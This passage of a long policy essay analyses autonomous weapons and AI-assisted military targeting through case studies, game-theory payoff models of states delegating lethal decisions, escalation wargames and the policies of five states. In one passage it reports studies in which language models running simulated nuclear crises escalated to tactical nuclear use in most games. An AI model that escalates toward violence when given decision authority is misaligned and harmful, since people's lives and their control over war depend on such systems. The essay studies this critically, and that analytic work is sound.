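That check would have taken little staff time. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, which 21 people could cover in one eight-hour shift. A school building stays in place during the check. Staff can check fixed targets in the weeks before a war begins, so the checks need not sacrifice surprise on the first day.

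Defense One argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it, and witnesses raised a similar concern in Congress in September, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This is plausible, but the error had been in the database for years, so a slower process could have missed it too. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's practices, not the use of AI as such. It cites an American strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after people misidentified the target.

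Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software may well be better at this than at choosing targets. It can compare every site on a list with recent images and public records, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes of someone's time.

### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

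The strongest argument against relying on people is that they often make mistakes even when no software is involved. Trabucco and Heller describe an incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw a group of people cutting grass near the site of earlier attacks. The soldiers mistook the group's sickles for rifles and assumed the people were men because they were not wearing headscarves. The group were women and girls, aged six to seventeen, who were using their scarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four.

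Heat, noise, lack of sleep and fear all make such errors more likely. Soldiers who expect to meet the enemy tend to see an unknown vehicle as hostile, and experiments have found that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. A machine has none of these problems. It also has no life to protect, so it could wait for a clearer view even if the enemy destroyed it in the meantime. To gain this advantage, a commander would have to be willing to lose some expensive weapons.

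Trabucco and Heller think that machines will eventually obey the law better than soldiers in at least some situations, but they acknowledge that nobody has done the systematic comparison that would prove it. They want researchers to list the mental tasks that each legal duty requires and measure how well people and machines perform them.

Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a doorway security system that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95% accuracy. If a drone detected armed people equally well and wrongly flagged 5% of unarmed ones, then in a town where 10 of every 1,000 people carry weapons, it would flag about 10 armed people and 50 unarmed ones. As with Patriot in 2003, even a small error rate can make some or most of the targets wrong when far more people should be spared than attacked. Their suggested remedy is better. They would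 let the weapon attack only things that are unmistakably military, and accept that it will miss other targets.

The legal duty to take precautions includes the choice of weapon, so Trabucco and Heller argue that if machines proved more accurate than people, a state that owned them would be legally required to use them. On this view, a treaty that required less accurate human decisions would cause more deaths in order to keep people in control.

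Cummings proposes replacing human control during an attack with certification of the weapon beforehand. People would still choose the target, but rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thought in 2019 that weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, and that vision software based on machine learning did not meet it for moving ones. Her second judgment is seven years old and is weak evidence about current software, but the test still makes sense.

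Like the Pentagon's senior review, certification would add no delay in combat, so it would appeal to a state that worries about its rivals. But the missiles that hit the school in Minab were reportedly Tomahawks, and they seem to have flown where people sent them, so certifying the weapon would not have helped. Rare errors are also very hard to find by testing. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is under 1% therefore takes around 300 trials without a mistake. Showing that an air-defence system mistakes fewer than one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile would take about 60,000 flights without a mistake, more than the coalition flew in the whole 2003 campaign.

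Not all soldiers who have made such mistakes conclude that machines should take over. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos describes a battle in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. His Ranger platoon had been fighting for twenty hours when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his own.

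Ramos accepts that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to decide in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. His story supports using such software better than it supports relying on human judgment, since it shows a skilled person misled by sources that agreed with each other, much like the officers who fired at the F/A-18. He would allow autonomous weapons in uncluttered places such as the sky at high altitude. But Patriot's errors happened in the sky, so the number of friendly aircraft may matter more than the terrain.

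### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky assume, as optimists do, that autonomous weapons obey the law at least as well as soldiers, but they still object to them. They argue that the law of war permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, once declined to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers, although shooting him would have been lawful. A weapon that attacks every lawful target would have killed him, and armies fighting with such weapons could use the full force that the law allows, all the time.

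They say a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that the objection would weaken if engineers built weapons that also held back. They see few signs that any state plans to build such weapons.

A commander can show some restraint in advance, for instance by leaving a barracks off the target list, but cannot anticipate the man with the trousers. An operator watching radar symbols would not see him, so the argument is strongest for infantry combat and for drones with good cameras, and weak for missile defence. It also doesn't show that human control is efficient. Sparing a lawful target is a military disadvantage, which Shany and Shereshevsky think is worth accepting.

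Autonomous weapons are distinguished from software that only recommends targets because the person who receives the recommendation can still refuse it. An officer with 20 seconds to review each name can refuse, but is unlikely to find a reason to in that time.

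## When one state's cost becomes a rival's advantage

Human control can prevent a force from making some valid attacks without helping its rival. The rival gains only if it lets its weapons make the same decisions and fights better as a result. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, was expressing the fear that a rival will do this when he told a summit on military AI in February 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma". According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), he meant that they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries.

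In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two prisoners separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whether or not the other informs too. But if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. Whether governments face the same dilemma over autonomous weapons depends on the size of a few gains and losses.

### Four possible games

Two states each choose whether to keep human control of their weapons or delegate it to machines. If both keep control, each gets 0. If only one delegates, it gains a military advantage *g* and its rival loses *l*. Any state that delegates also loses *e*, the harm from its weapons' errors, counted only as far as that state cares about it. If both delegate, neither has an advantage, and each loses a further *s* because automated forces facing each other make the situation less stable.

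| | Rival keeps control | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| State keeps control | 0 | −l |
| State delegates | g − e | −e − s |

If the rival keeps control, delegating pays when g is greater than e. If the rival delegates, delegating pays when l is greater than e + s. That gives four cases:

| Case | Condition | What the state does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | g > e and l > e + s | Delegates whatever the rival does | Drones hunting tanks under heavy jamming, far from civilians |
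| Assurance game | g < e and l > e + s | Does the same as the rival | Drones hunting infantry in a town |
| Chicken | g > e and l < e + s | Does the opposite of the rival | Swarms close to both sides' nuclear forces |
| Control is best | g < e and l < e + s | Keeps control whatever the rival does | A planned strike on a fixed site |

The examples are rough judgments, and a different battlefield could move any of them to another row. A ship's gun over open sea is a special case because e and s are both close to zero. Two navies can both switch their guns to automatic without either being worse off, so there is no dilemma.

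In a true prisoner's dilemma, a government would delegate lethal authority to machines even if it were certain that its rivals would not. A rival's progress could raise the stakes but would not change the decision. Officials often describe something closer to an assurance game, in which a government keeps control until its rival gives it up. Brekelmans said that Russia and China "are moving very fast", which he thought made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes a clearer example, a 2016 statement by Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense. Work said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines, except in fields such as cyber warfare where events move faster than people can react. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to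 delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

To cooperate in an assurance game, two governments need only be confident of each other's intentions, because neither wants to cheat, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma that confidence makes cheating more tempting. Neither quotation is strong evidence of what a government would do, because officials like to present their own side as the reluctant one, and Brekelmans was talking about military AI in general.

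The war in Ukraine is a better test, because no agreement on autonomous weapons restrains either army. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, notes that Ukraine's stated policy keeps final decisions with people. It adds that weapons able to identify, rank and pursue several kinds of target with no human action had not appeared by the end of 2025. This suggests that delegating these decisions to weapons does not always give an advantage. But the technology may not have been ready, or terminal guidance may already have delivered most of the benefit, which would make g small.

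### A rival that cares less about errors

In this model, a state with a lower ethical threshold has a smaller e, so a government that disregards civilian deaths has a small e however many civilians its weapons kill. It cannot easily reduce e to zero, because any army is harmed when its weapons hit its own troops or are wasted on wrecks.

Suppose g = 3, l = 8 and s = 2, in arbitrary units. A scrupulous state has e = 4 and a less scrupulous one has e = 1. Each cell below lists the scrupulous state's result first.

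| | Less scrupulous state keeps control | Less scrupulous state delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous state keeps control | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| Scrupulous state delegates | −1, −8 | −6, −3 |

The scrupulous state prefers to keep control if its rival does, since delegating alone would leave it at −1 instead of 0. The less scrupulous state does better by delegating in both cases. It gets 2 instead of 0 if its rival keeps control, and −3 instead of −8 if its rival delegates. The scrupulous state expects this, so it delegates too, which gives it −6 instead of −8. They end at −6 and −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would each get if both kept control.

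This is the best case for a binding agreement, and it fills the gap between steps 4 and 5 of the original argument. Without a treaty, the less scrupulous state will delegate whatever its rival does, but it would still gain 3 from a treaty that both sides kept. So someone who expects Russia or China to delegate today can consistently ask for a rule that binds them, provided they think those states would keep it.

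A lower ethical threshold doesn't always cause this problem. With these values of g, l and s, a state delegates whatever its rival does only if its e is below 3. Between 3 and 6 it copies its rival, and above 6 it always keeps control. A state with e = 3.5 cares less about errors than one with e = 5.5, but both could keep control without a treaty as long as each knew what the other intended.

Very strong scruples create a different problem. If the scrupulous state's e rises from 4 to 7, it would rather stay at −8 than delegate and end up at −9. Its rival can then delegate alone and keep its gain of 2, so the rival has no reason to sign an agreement. Human Rights Watch's moral objection, which holds whatever Russia or China does, amounts to a very large e. A government that adopts this objection gives up the threat to delegate, which in this model is the rival's only reason to negotiate. The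 government may still be right to adopt it, because a better bargaining position is a poor reason to do something wrong. But it would then need another way to persuade its rival, such as trade penalties that outweigh the rival's gain of 2.

### Repeated play

A treaty does not remove the temptation to cheat. If both states have promised to keep human control, either can still get a payoff of 2 by secretly handing control to machines. An unscrupulous state would do so if the two dealt with each other only once, but states deal with each other for decades, and one that cheats may lose the agreement.

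Suppose the agreement ends *k* rounds after the cheating starts, and both states delegate from then on. The cheat gets 2 in each of the first k rounds and −3 in every later one. A state that complies gets 0 throughout. The comparison depends on the discount factor *d*, which measures how much a state values the next round compared with this one. If d = 0.8, a gain next year is worth 80% as much as the same gain now. The cheat's total is

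2 × (1 − d^k) ÷ (1 − d) − 3 × d^k ÷ (1 − d)

and complying is at least as good when this is zero or less, which simplifies to

d^k ≥ 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.4

so d must be at least 0.4^(1/k).

| Rounds before cheating ends the agreement | Lowest discount factor at which the less scrupulous state complies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

Suppose each round lasts a year. Even a rather impatient government would comply if cheating ended the agreement within a year, but only a very patient one would if that took ten years. The discount factor also has to include the chance that the agreement will collapse for some other reason. If a government sees a 30% chance of that each year, its discount factor can't be higher than 0.7, however patient it is. With a discount factor of 0.7, it would comply if cheating ended the agreement in two years but not if it took four.

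The k rounds include the time the other side needs to discover the cheating, which may be long when the evidence is in software, and the time it then needs to respond. If the compliant state has to design and test its own autonomous weapons from scratch, the cheat keeps its advantage for years after the cheating is discovered. A state could shorten this period by keeping tested weapons in storage, although its rival might reasonably suspect that it planned to use them.

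For any values of g, e and s, the condition is

d^k ≥ (g − e) ÷ (g + s)

A state with a lower ethical threshold is therefore harder to hold to an agreement. If the less scrupulous state's e falls from 1 to 0, the discount factor it needs with a four-round delay rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Cutting the delay to two rounds would lower the factor to 0.77, so faster detection and response can make up for a rival that cares less about errors.

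Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. They discuss the most advanced AI in general, not weapons. Such a claim could be true even if each government would cheat in a single round, for example because they face the same choice repeatedly.

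### More rivals and less certainty

So far, each state has known the other's payoffs, but a scrupulous state may not know whether its rival has an e of 1 or 4. If it thinks its rival will keep control with probability *p*, its average payoff is −8 × (1 − p) from keeping control and −1 × p − 6 × (1 − p) from delegating. Keeping control is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Two scrupulous states that each put *p* at 60% would both delegate and each end up with −6, although neither wanted an advantage over the other.

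Having more rivals makes this worse. Suppose a state thinks each of its rivals is 90% likely to keep control, and that it will lose 8 if any of them delegates while it keeps control itself. With three rivals, the chance that all of them keep control is 73%, which is high enough for the state to keep control too. With four, the chance falls to 66%, which is too low, so the state delegates. The calculation unrealistically treats the rivals' decisions as independent and equally dangerous, but it shows why an agreement between two powers may fail if a third stays outside it.

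Secrecy can also end an agreement that nobody has broken. If in 10% of rounds one state wrongly concludes that the other is cheating, an agreement that ends at the first accusation will last ten rounds on average. A more forgiving agreement, with a temporary penalty and an inquiry, would survive more mistakes but also punish real cheats less.

The repeated game also depends on later rounds in which a state that cheats can be punished. If a state could win a war with a surprise attack by autonomous weapons, it would never face that punishment. The threat of it would then not hold the state to the agreement, however high its discount factor. This is a reason to worry more about weapons that could decide a war in a day than about those that slowly improve an army's hit rate.

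### Escalation between automated forces

The value of s in the example is arbitrary, and a higher one wouldn't necessarily help. If s rises from 2 to 5, fear of instability restrains the scrupulous state, which would rather keep control and lose 8 than delegate and lose 9. The less scrupulous state, which needs restraint more, still prefers −6 to −8, so it delegates whatever its rival does and now gains 2 at that rival's expense.

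Altmann and Sauer give the main argument that s is large. They imagine two swarms waiting close together during a political crisis. Each side's software has to react to signs of attack within a split second, or that side risks losing its drones before they can act. One swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket and fires, the other fires back, and the crisis becomes a war before anyone can intervene. During the Cold War, people who received false warnings of nuclear attack usually had at least ten minutes to check them.

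Their evidence that automated systems provoke each other comes from commerce. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. High-speed trading software played an essential part in the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange on 6 May 2010, until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. No authority can suspend a battle in the same way. These examples make the danger credible but don't show how often it would arise between armed drones. A trading program has to act on other programs' prices, whereas an army could program its drones to back away from anything unexpected.

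Altmann and Sauer also argue that swarms would reward whoever attacked first, because swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and are hard to defend against. They don't expect these dangers against an opponent without such weapons, so s applies in the model only when both sides delegate.

In 2020 RAND, an American research organization, published a study of a wargame between China and an alliance of the United States, Japan and South Korea, in which both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. Players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, and RAND found that the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer 2021) highlights one case in which forces on "full auto" reacted violently to a situation that their commanders had not foreseen and had not meant to meet with force.

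The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, describes the game move by move. Japan and the United States held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their missile defences fully autonomous, while China only watched. China's AI then ordered one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations. An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank, and China shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

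Most of these steps did not depend on split-second reactions. The American players misread a strange order from a machine, China's players seem to have thought attacking uncrewed targets carried little risk, and people decided that China's behaviour had become unacceptable. So the game supports a large s, but misunderstanding may have contributed more to it than speed.

RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. That was broadly how Japan and the United States fought, while China relied more on machines for decisions and on crewed vessels for fighting. But China decided when to escalate, and Japan and the United States found themselves reacting. This is one of the few pieces of evidence about l, and it supports the view that human control is a handicap. RAND called the study exploratory, however, and other players might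 have behaved quite differently.

The game also casts some doubt on the assumption that s arises only when both sides delegate, because escalation occurred even though one side mostly kept people in charge of decisions. If the added danger of delegating alone lowered the less scrupulous state's payoff by more than 2, that state would no longer want to delegate alone. It would then have the preferences of an assurance game, and an agreement would be much easier to keep. China's players did win, though, so they may have thought the danger was worth it.

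CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two games from early 2023 and concludes that AI does not make crises more dangerous on its own. The 29 players, all with at least ten years of experience in national security, ran an invented country, Green State, in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organizers randomly divided them into two groups, only one of which knew how much AI the rival used. In the opening round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure. CSIS also complained that nobody had properly tested earlier claims that AI leads to escalation.

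The complaint is fair, but the experiment could not have detected most of what Altmann and Sauer fear. The organizers varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not whether weapons could attack without approval. They also fixed Purple State's moves in advance, so two automated forces could not provoke each other. The sample was small too. If the groups were about equal in size, a standard statistical test would have missed a real difference as large as 60% versus 90% about half the time.

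In several newer games, AI models make the decisions. Kenneth Payne of King's College London set language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). According to the college's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of accidents built into the simulation rather than by its own choice.

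League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne's games. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute, and the players avoided war for several turns, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. The designers were surprised and raised the stakes by giving one side tactical nuclear weapons. They concluded that nobody knows where AI escalation comes from. The contrast suggests that the results depend heavily on the scenario and the instructions.

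War on the Rocks objects that Payne's study reveals little about nuclear conflict under human control, which is still the more likely kind. The study's games are also weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because a drone that chooses which truck to hit does not choose whether its country uses a nuclear weapon. The results would matter more if a government let language models advise it on when to send the drones.

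Other games are mainly evidence of what experts worry about. In one that Stanford University's Hoover Institution ran in the autumn of 2025, the script had an AI-enabled defensive system help push a crisis over Taiwan out of control, as a participant explains in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*.

Human control can also lead to escalation, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed, so s should include only the extra danger from delegation. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that a person in the loop is not enough to prevent a disaster. He cites a CNN report from September about AI, false intelligence and a Chinese ship during the war with Iran.

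### Do the dangers outweigh the military gains?

Sauer accepts that autonomous weapons offer advantages, including faster reactions, fewer operators and less dependence on radio links, but argues that the long-term strategic and ethical risks "far outweigh" these short-term gains. He makes an exception for defences that shoot down incoming munitions, which protect soldiers and raise no humanitarian concern.

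He argues in part that g will not last. Autonomy is mostly software, which rivals can copy or steal at almost no cost, and much of the research takes place in civilian companies and universities. He therefore doubts that any country could keep a monopoly. This is persuasive for simple targeting software, but less so for the sensors, factories and training that a large force also needs. In the repeated game, fast copying, like fast detection, shortens the period in which a state can benefit from being the only one to delegate.

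Sauer also expects automated forces to make mistakes that people would catch. Good software still has 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code, so a system with several million lines has hundreds or thousands of them, and an enemy will try to find and exploit them. Sauer recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American nuclear missiles was a false alarm. Petrov relied on a gut feeling and his experience of the system's faults, and Sauer argues that a fully automated system could not have made the same decision. CNAS, the think tank where Paul Scharre works, adds that if competition forces armies to hand operations over to machines, people might also find it harder to end a war (CNAS 2021).

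Michael Horowitz sets out much of the case against this view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mainly about nuclear weapons. He writes that "militaries want their systems to work" and that commanders dislike giving up control over weapons that could start a larger war, whereas many predictions of disaster assume that armed forces will field systems they can't trust. Software that recognizes a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. He expects governments to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. He concludes that there is no empirical evidence yet to show whether the optimists or the pessimists are right.

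That makes it hard to accept Sauer's claim that the risks "far outweigh" the gains. He lists the risks carefully but has no way to measure the two against each other, and his best evidence on escalation is one wargame. But Horowitz's argument is weaker for cheap drones than for nuclear forces, since the policy of moving at "wartime speed" suggests armies will sometimes field drones before they fully trust them.

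Sauer writes that great powers should restrain these weapons out of self-interest. Even if he is right, his conclusion supports a treaty much better than it supports restraint by one state alone. In the worked example, mutual delegation leaves the less scrupulous state at −3 when it could have had 0, but that state still does better by delegating, whatever its rival chooses. Sauer himself asks for a multilateral rule.

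Horowitz suggests a more modest step, an agreement modelled on the one the American and Soviet navies used for managing incidents at sea. Governments would share information about how they deploy autonomous systems, so that an accident would be less likely to start a fight. If this reduced s from 2 to 0, mutual delegation would leave the two states at −4 and −1 instead of −6 and −3. But states would then have less to fear from the collapse of a human-control agreement. With a four-round delay, the less scrupulous state would need a discount factor of 0.90 to keep such an agreement, up from 0.80.

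## Whether less restrained states delegate more and gain by it

In the worked example, the less scrupulous state handed control to its weapons whatever its rival did, because it cared less about their errors. American diplomats make a similar argument about real states. According to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, they repeatedly argue that fixed standards of control would weaken a force against adversaries who face no such limits. Their argument assumes that less restrained states delegate more and that states gain by fighting with fewer restraints. Little evidence supports either assumption as a general rule.

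### What five states say and do

The table compares five states that are fighting with drones or buying them in large numbers. The third column lists autonomous weapons whose existence nobody seriously disputes. The last column lists claims made by sellers, soldiers or an enemy.

| State | Stated policy | Known autonomous weapons | Claimed but unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No ban, but "appropriate" human judgment | Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis in automatic mode | Officials have not said whether there are offensive ones |
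| China | Would ban only weapons with five features at once | Harpy, automatic ship guns | Export drones advertised as fully autonomous |
| Russia | Existing law is enough | Automatic ship guns | Lancet and V2U drones that choose their own targets |
| Israel | Existing law is enough | Harpy, automatic protection for tanks | Twenty-second checks of targets that software proposed |
| Ukraine | People make the final decision | Patriot in automatic mode | Small attacks by drones without human approval |

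All five states have autonomous weapons, and most of the undisputed ones are defensive. The clearest exception is the Harpy, which is also the best-documented case of delegation. Israel, a democracy, sold it to China, an authoritarian state, in the 1990s.

American policy allows considerable delegation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that the United States does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any, but they have said that competitors may compel it to.

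President Trump went further in June 2026, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The order justified this partly by asserting that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", but it named no competitor and cited no example. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, and called for a new review every year.

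The order requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and correct them as needed, and it does not openly call for looser control. This requirement resembles a supervision rule but does not specify how quickly a person must be able to act. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Secretary Hegseth how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new directive shortened testing or reduced human judgment. His concern was reasonable because the Arms Control Association had already interpreted a January order on AI suppliers as a sign that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

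On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is meant to bring together buying drones and using them in combat, and that it needs legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a deadline of January 7, 2027 for nominating a commander and aims for a working headquarters by October 1. According to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

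The name "Autonomous Warfare Command" suggests more delegation than the command's plans do. Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange". The mission doesn't specify who approves an attack, so a fleet of remotely piloted drones would satisfy it. The budget request doesn't show how much will be delegated either. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts the Pentagon's request at $74 billion, triple its previous spending on autonomous warfare, but that sum covers defences against drones as well as drones.

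American forces have also gained speed from software that recommends targets, which is not in itself delegation. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that AI helped them strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack. The United States first used its LUCAS attack drone in combat on the same day. Engineers copied it from the Iranian Shahed-136, according to Simkins (2026) in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*. A drone of that type normally flies to coordinates that somebody chose before launch. Harvard's Belfer Center, in an undated assessment, judged that the fully autonomous weapons planned for defending Taiwan were at least five years from ready.

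### China's definition and its officers

China's narrow definition of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons would greatly weaken the ban it says it would accept, even though that offer makes it look like the strictest of the great powers. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China would prohibit a weapon only if it met all five of these conditions: it is lethal, it works without human control throughout its mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that carry it beyond what people expected.

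The Harpy is lethal and operates on its own after launch, but China could keep its Harpys under the ban it proposes because they attack only radars and don't learn. China could also build a swarm that hunts infantry, as long as a person could shut it off.

Some Chinese military strategists expect combat to become too fast for human minds and think people may have to leave some decisions to machines, according to Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study for CNAS. But when Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), he found defence experts worrying about poor data, weak networks and AI that commanders could not trust.

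Officers in any country publish ideas that their superiors never adopt, so these articles may not reflect Chinese policy. They also don't contradict the diplomats, because the five-part definition permits nearly everything the officers discuss. Outsiders have little other evidence. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* notes that China, unlike many Western states, publishes no detailed procedure for the legal review of new weapons. In 2019 the American defense secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes with full autonomy. Because this was a rival's description of sales material, it is weak evidence of what the drones could do, and even weaker evidence of what China's own forces do.

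### Russia, Ukraine and Israel

Critics of restraint cite Russia most often, but the evidence that it delegates is thin. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, writes that both armies in Ukraine have used drones with a fully autonomous mode, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher. He adds in a footnote that it is unclear whether either has attacked in that mode, since a person normally supervises the mission. He also repeats a report that Russia wants AI to run a third of its military by 2030, though that target would be hard to define.

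In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Its analysts examined the drone's parts and found a processor powerful enough to make this plausible. Still, the claim comes from Russia's enemy, and nobody can tell from a processor whether a person approved an attack.

Russia's many fibre-optic drones keep a pilot in control, but that has not made Russian attacks humane. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians around Kherson. The operators could see their victims on video. A state willing to do this has little ethical restraint, but it still used people to select the targets.

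Ukraine's government promises that people will make the final decision, but most specific claims of delegating it to machines come from the Ukrainian side. The drone company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout had carried out a few attacks without a human operator, a year before the reported test near Chasiv Yar. Both claims come from developers, who benefit if buyers think their software works. At least one Ukrainian manufacturer has stressed the risks instead. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a drone developer thought the attack in Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

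Israel has the strongest record of building autonomous weapons, but the most serious allegations against it concern software that only recommended targets. The officers who described Lavender also said that the army accepted up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking militant, and more for a senior commander. The Lieber Institute repeats these figures as fact, but they come from the officers' testimony. The Israeli military says it weighs expected civilian harm separately for each target. If the officers are right, Israel loosened its limits on civilian deaths while people still approved every attack.

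So the five states don't fit the first assumption. This isn't strong evidence against it, because China and Russia keep more secret than the United States, where the Pentagon must report to Congress each year on autonomous weapons it approves or deploys. An authoritarian state could be delegating widely without outsiders knowing. That possibility is a reason for uncertainty, but the White House memorandum treats the point as settled.

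Military pressure may predict delegation better than scruples do. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), the political scientist Alexander Downes studied interstate wars from 1816 to 2003 and found that states targeted civilians mainly when a long war had made them desperate or when they wanted to annex land. Democracies were at least as likely as other states to do this, and more likely in wars of attrition. If desperation also leads states to delegate decisions to machines, a democracy short of soldiers and losing its radio links might delegate before a dictatorship that is winning.

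### Distrust of machines and distrust of officers

A dictator has a reason to like autonomous weapons, because they cannot plot against him or refuse an order unless somebody has programmed them to. Human commanders sometimes do refuse, as the Chinese general Xu Qinxian did in 1989 when he was ordered to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing.

Chinese leaders also have military reasons to doubt their officers. The army's own newspapers complain of "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. Kania thought the army might use machines to compensate for these weaknesses. In October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the Communist Party had expelled nine senior officers, including one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. Leaders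 who distrust their generals this much might well prefer to rely on algorithms.

A less restrained state might also fear the people who control the algorithm. A coup normally needs many soldiers to cooperate, whereas a few engineers with the right passwords might be able to redirect a thousand drones. China's political commissars share authority with military commanders so that no officer acts alone, and a weapon that selects its own targets is difficult to fit into that arrangement.

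In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge compared armies in the Vietnam War and the Iran-Iraq War. She found that leaders who feared coups restricted training, communication and initiative in ways that hurt their forces in battle. Such a leader would be reluctant to let a lieutenant release a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

The best historical case suggests that less restrained states are also cautious about delegating, though it involves nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders considered a system that would retaliate automatically if an American attack killed them. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), they rejected full automation and built Perimeter, in which a few officers in a deep bunker would make the final decision.

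These motives could lead to different choices for different decisions. A centralised regime may be drawn to weapons that apply limits set at headquarters, because they leave judgment to senior officers rather than junior ones. It would have less reason to want weapons whose behaviour headquarters could not predict.

Democracies have their own motive to automate, because voters dislike losing soldiers. Heller cites an American survey in which people who favoured autonomous weapons most often gave protecting troops as their reason. Russia's government has tolerated enormous casualties in Ukraine, and this lower ethical threshold, at least about its own soldiers' lives, reduces the pressure on it to automate. But remote control also keeps soldiers away from the front, so casualty aversion explains the demand for uncrewed weapons better than it explains delegation.

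### Does harming civilians win wars?

The second assumption is that the less restrained side fights better. No one can test this directly for autonomous weapons, because too few armies have used them in ways outsiders can observe. The closest evidence is about armies that attacked civilians or fired without trying to spare them.

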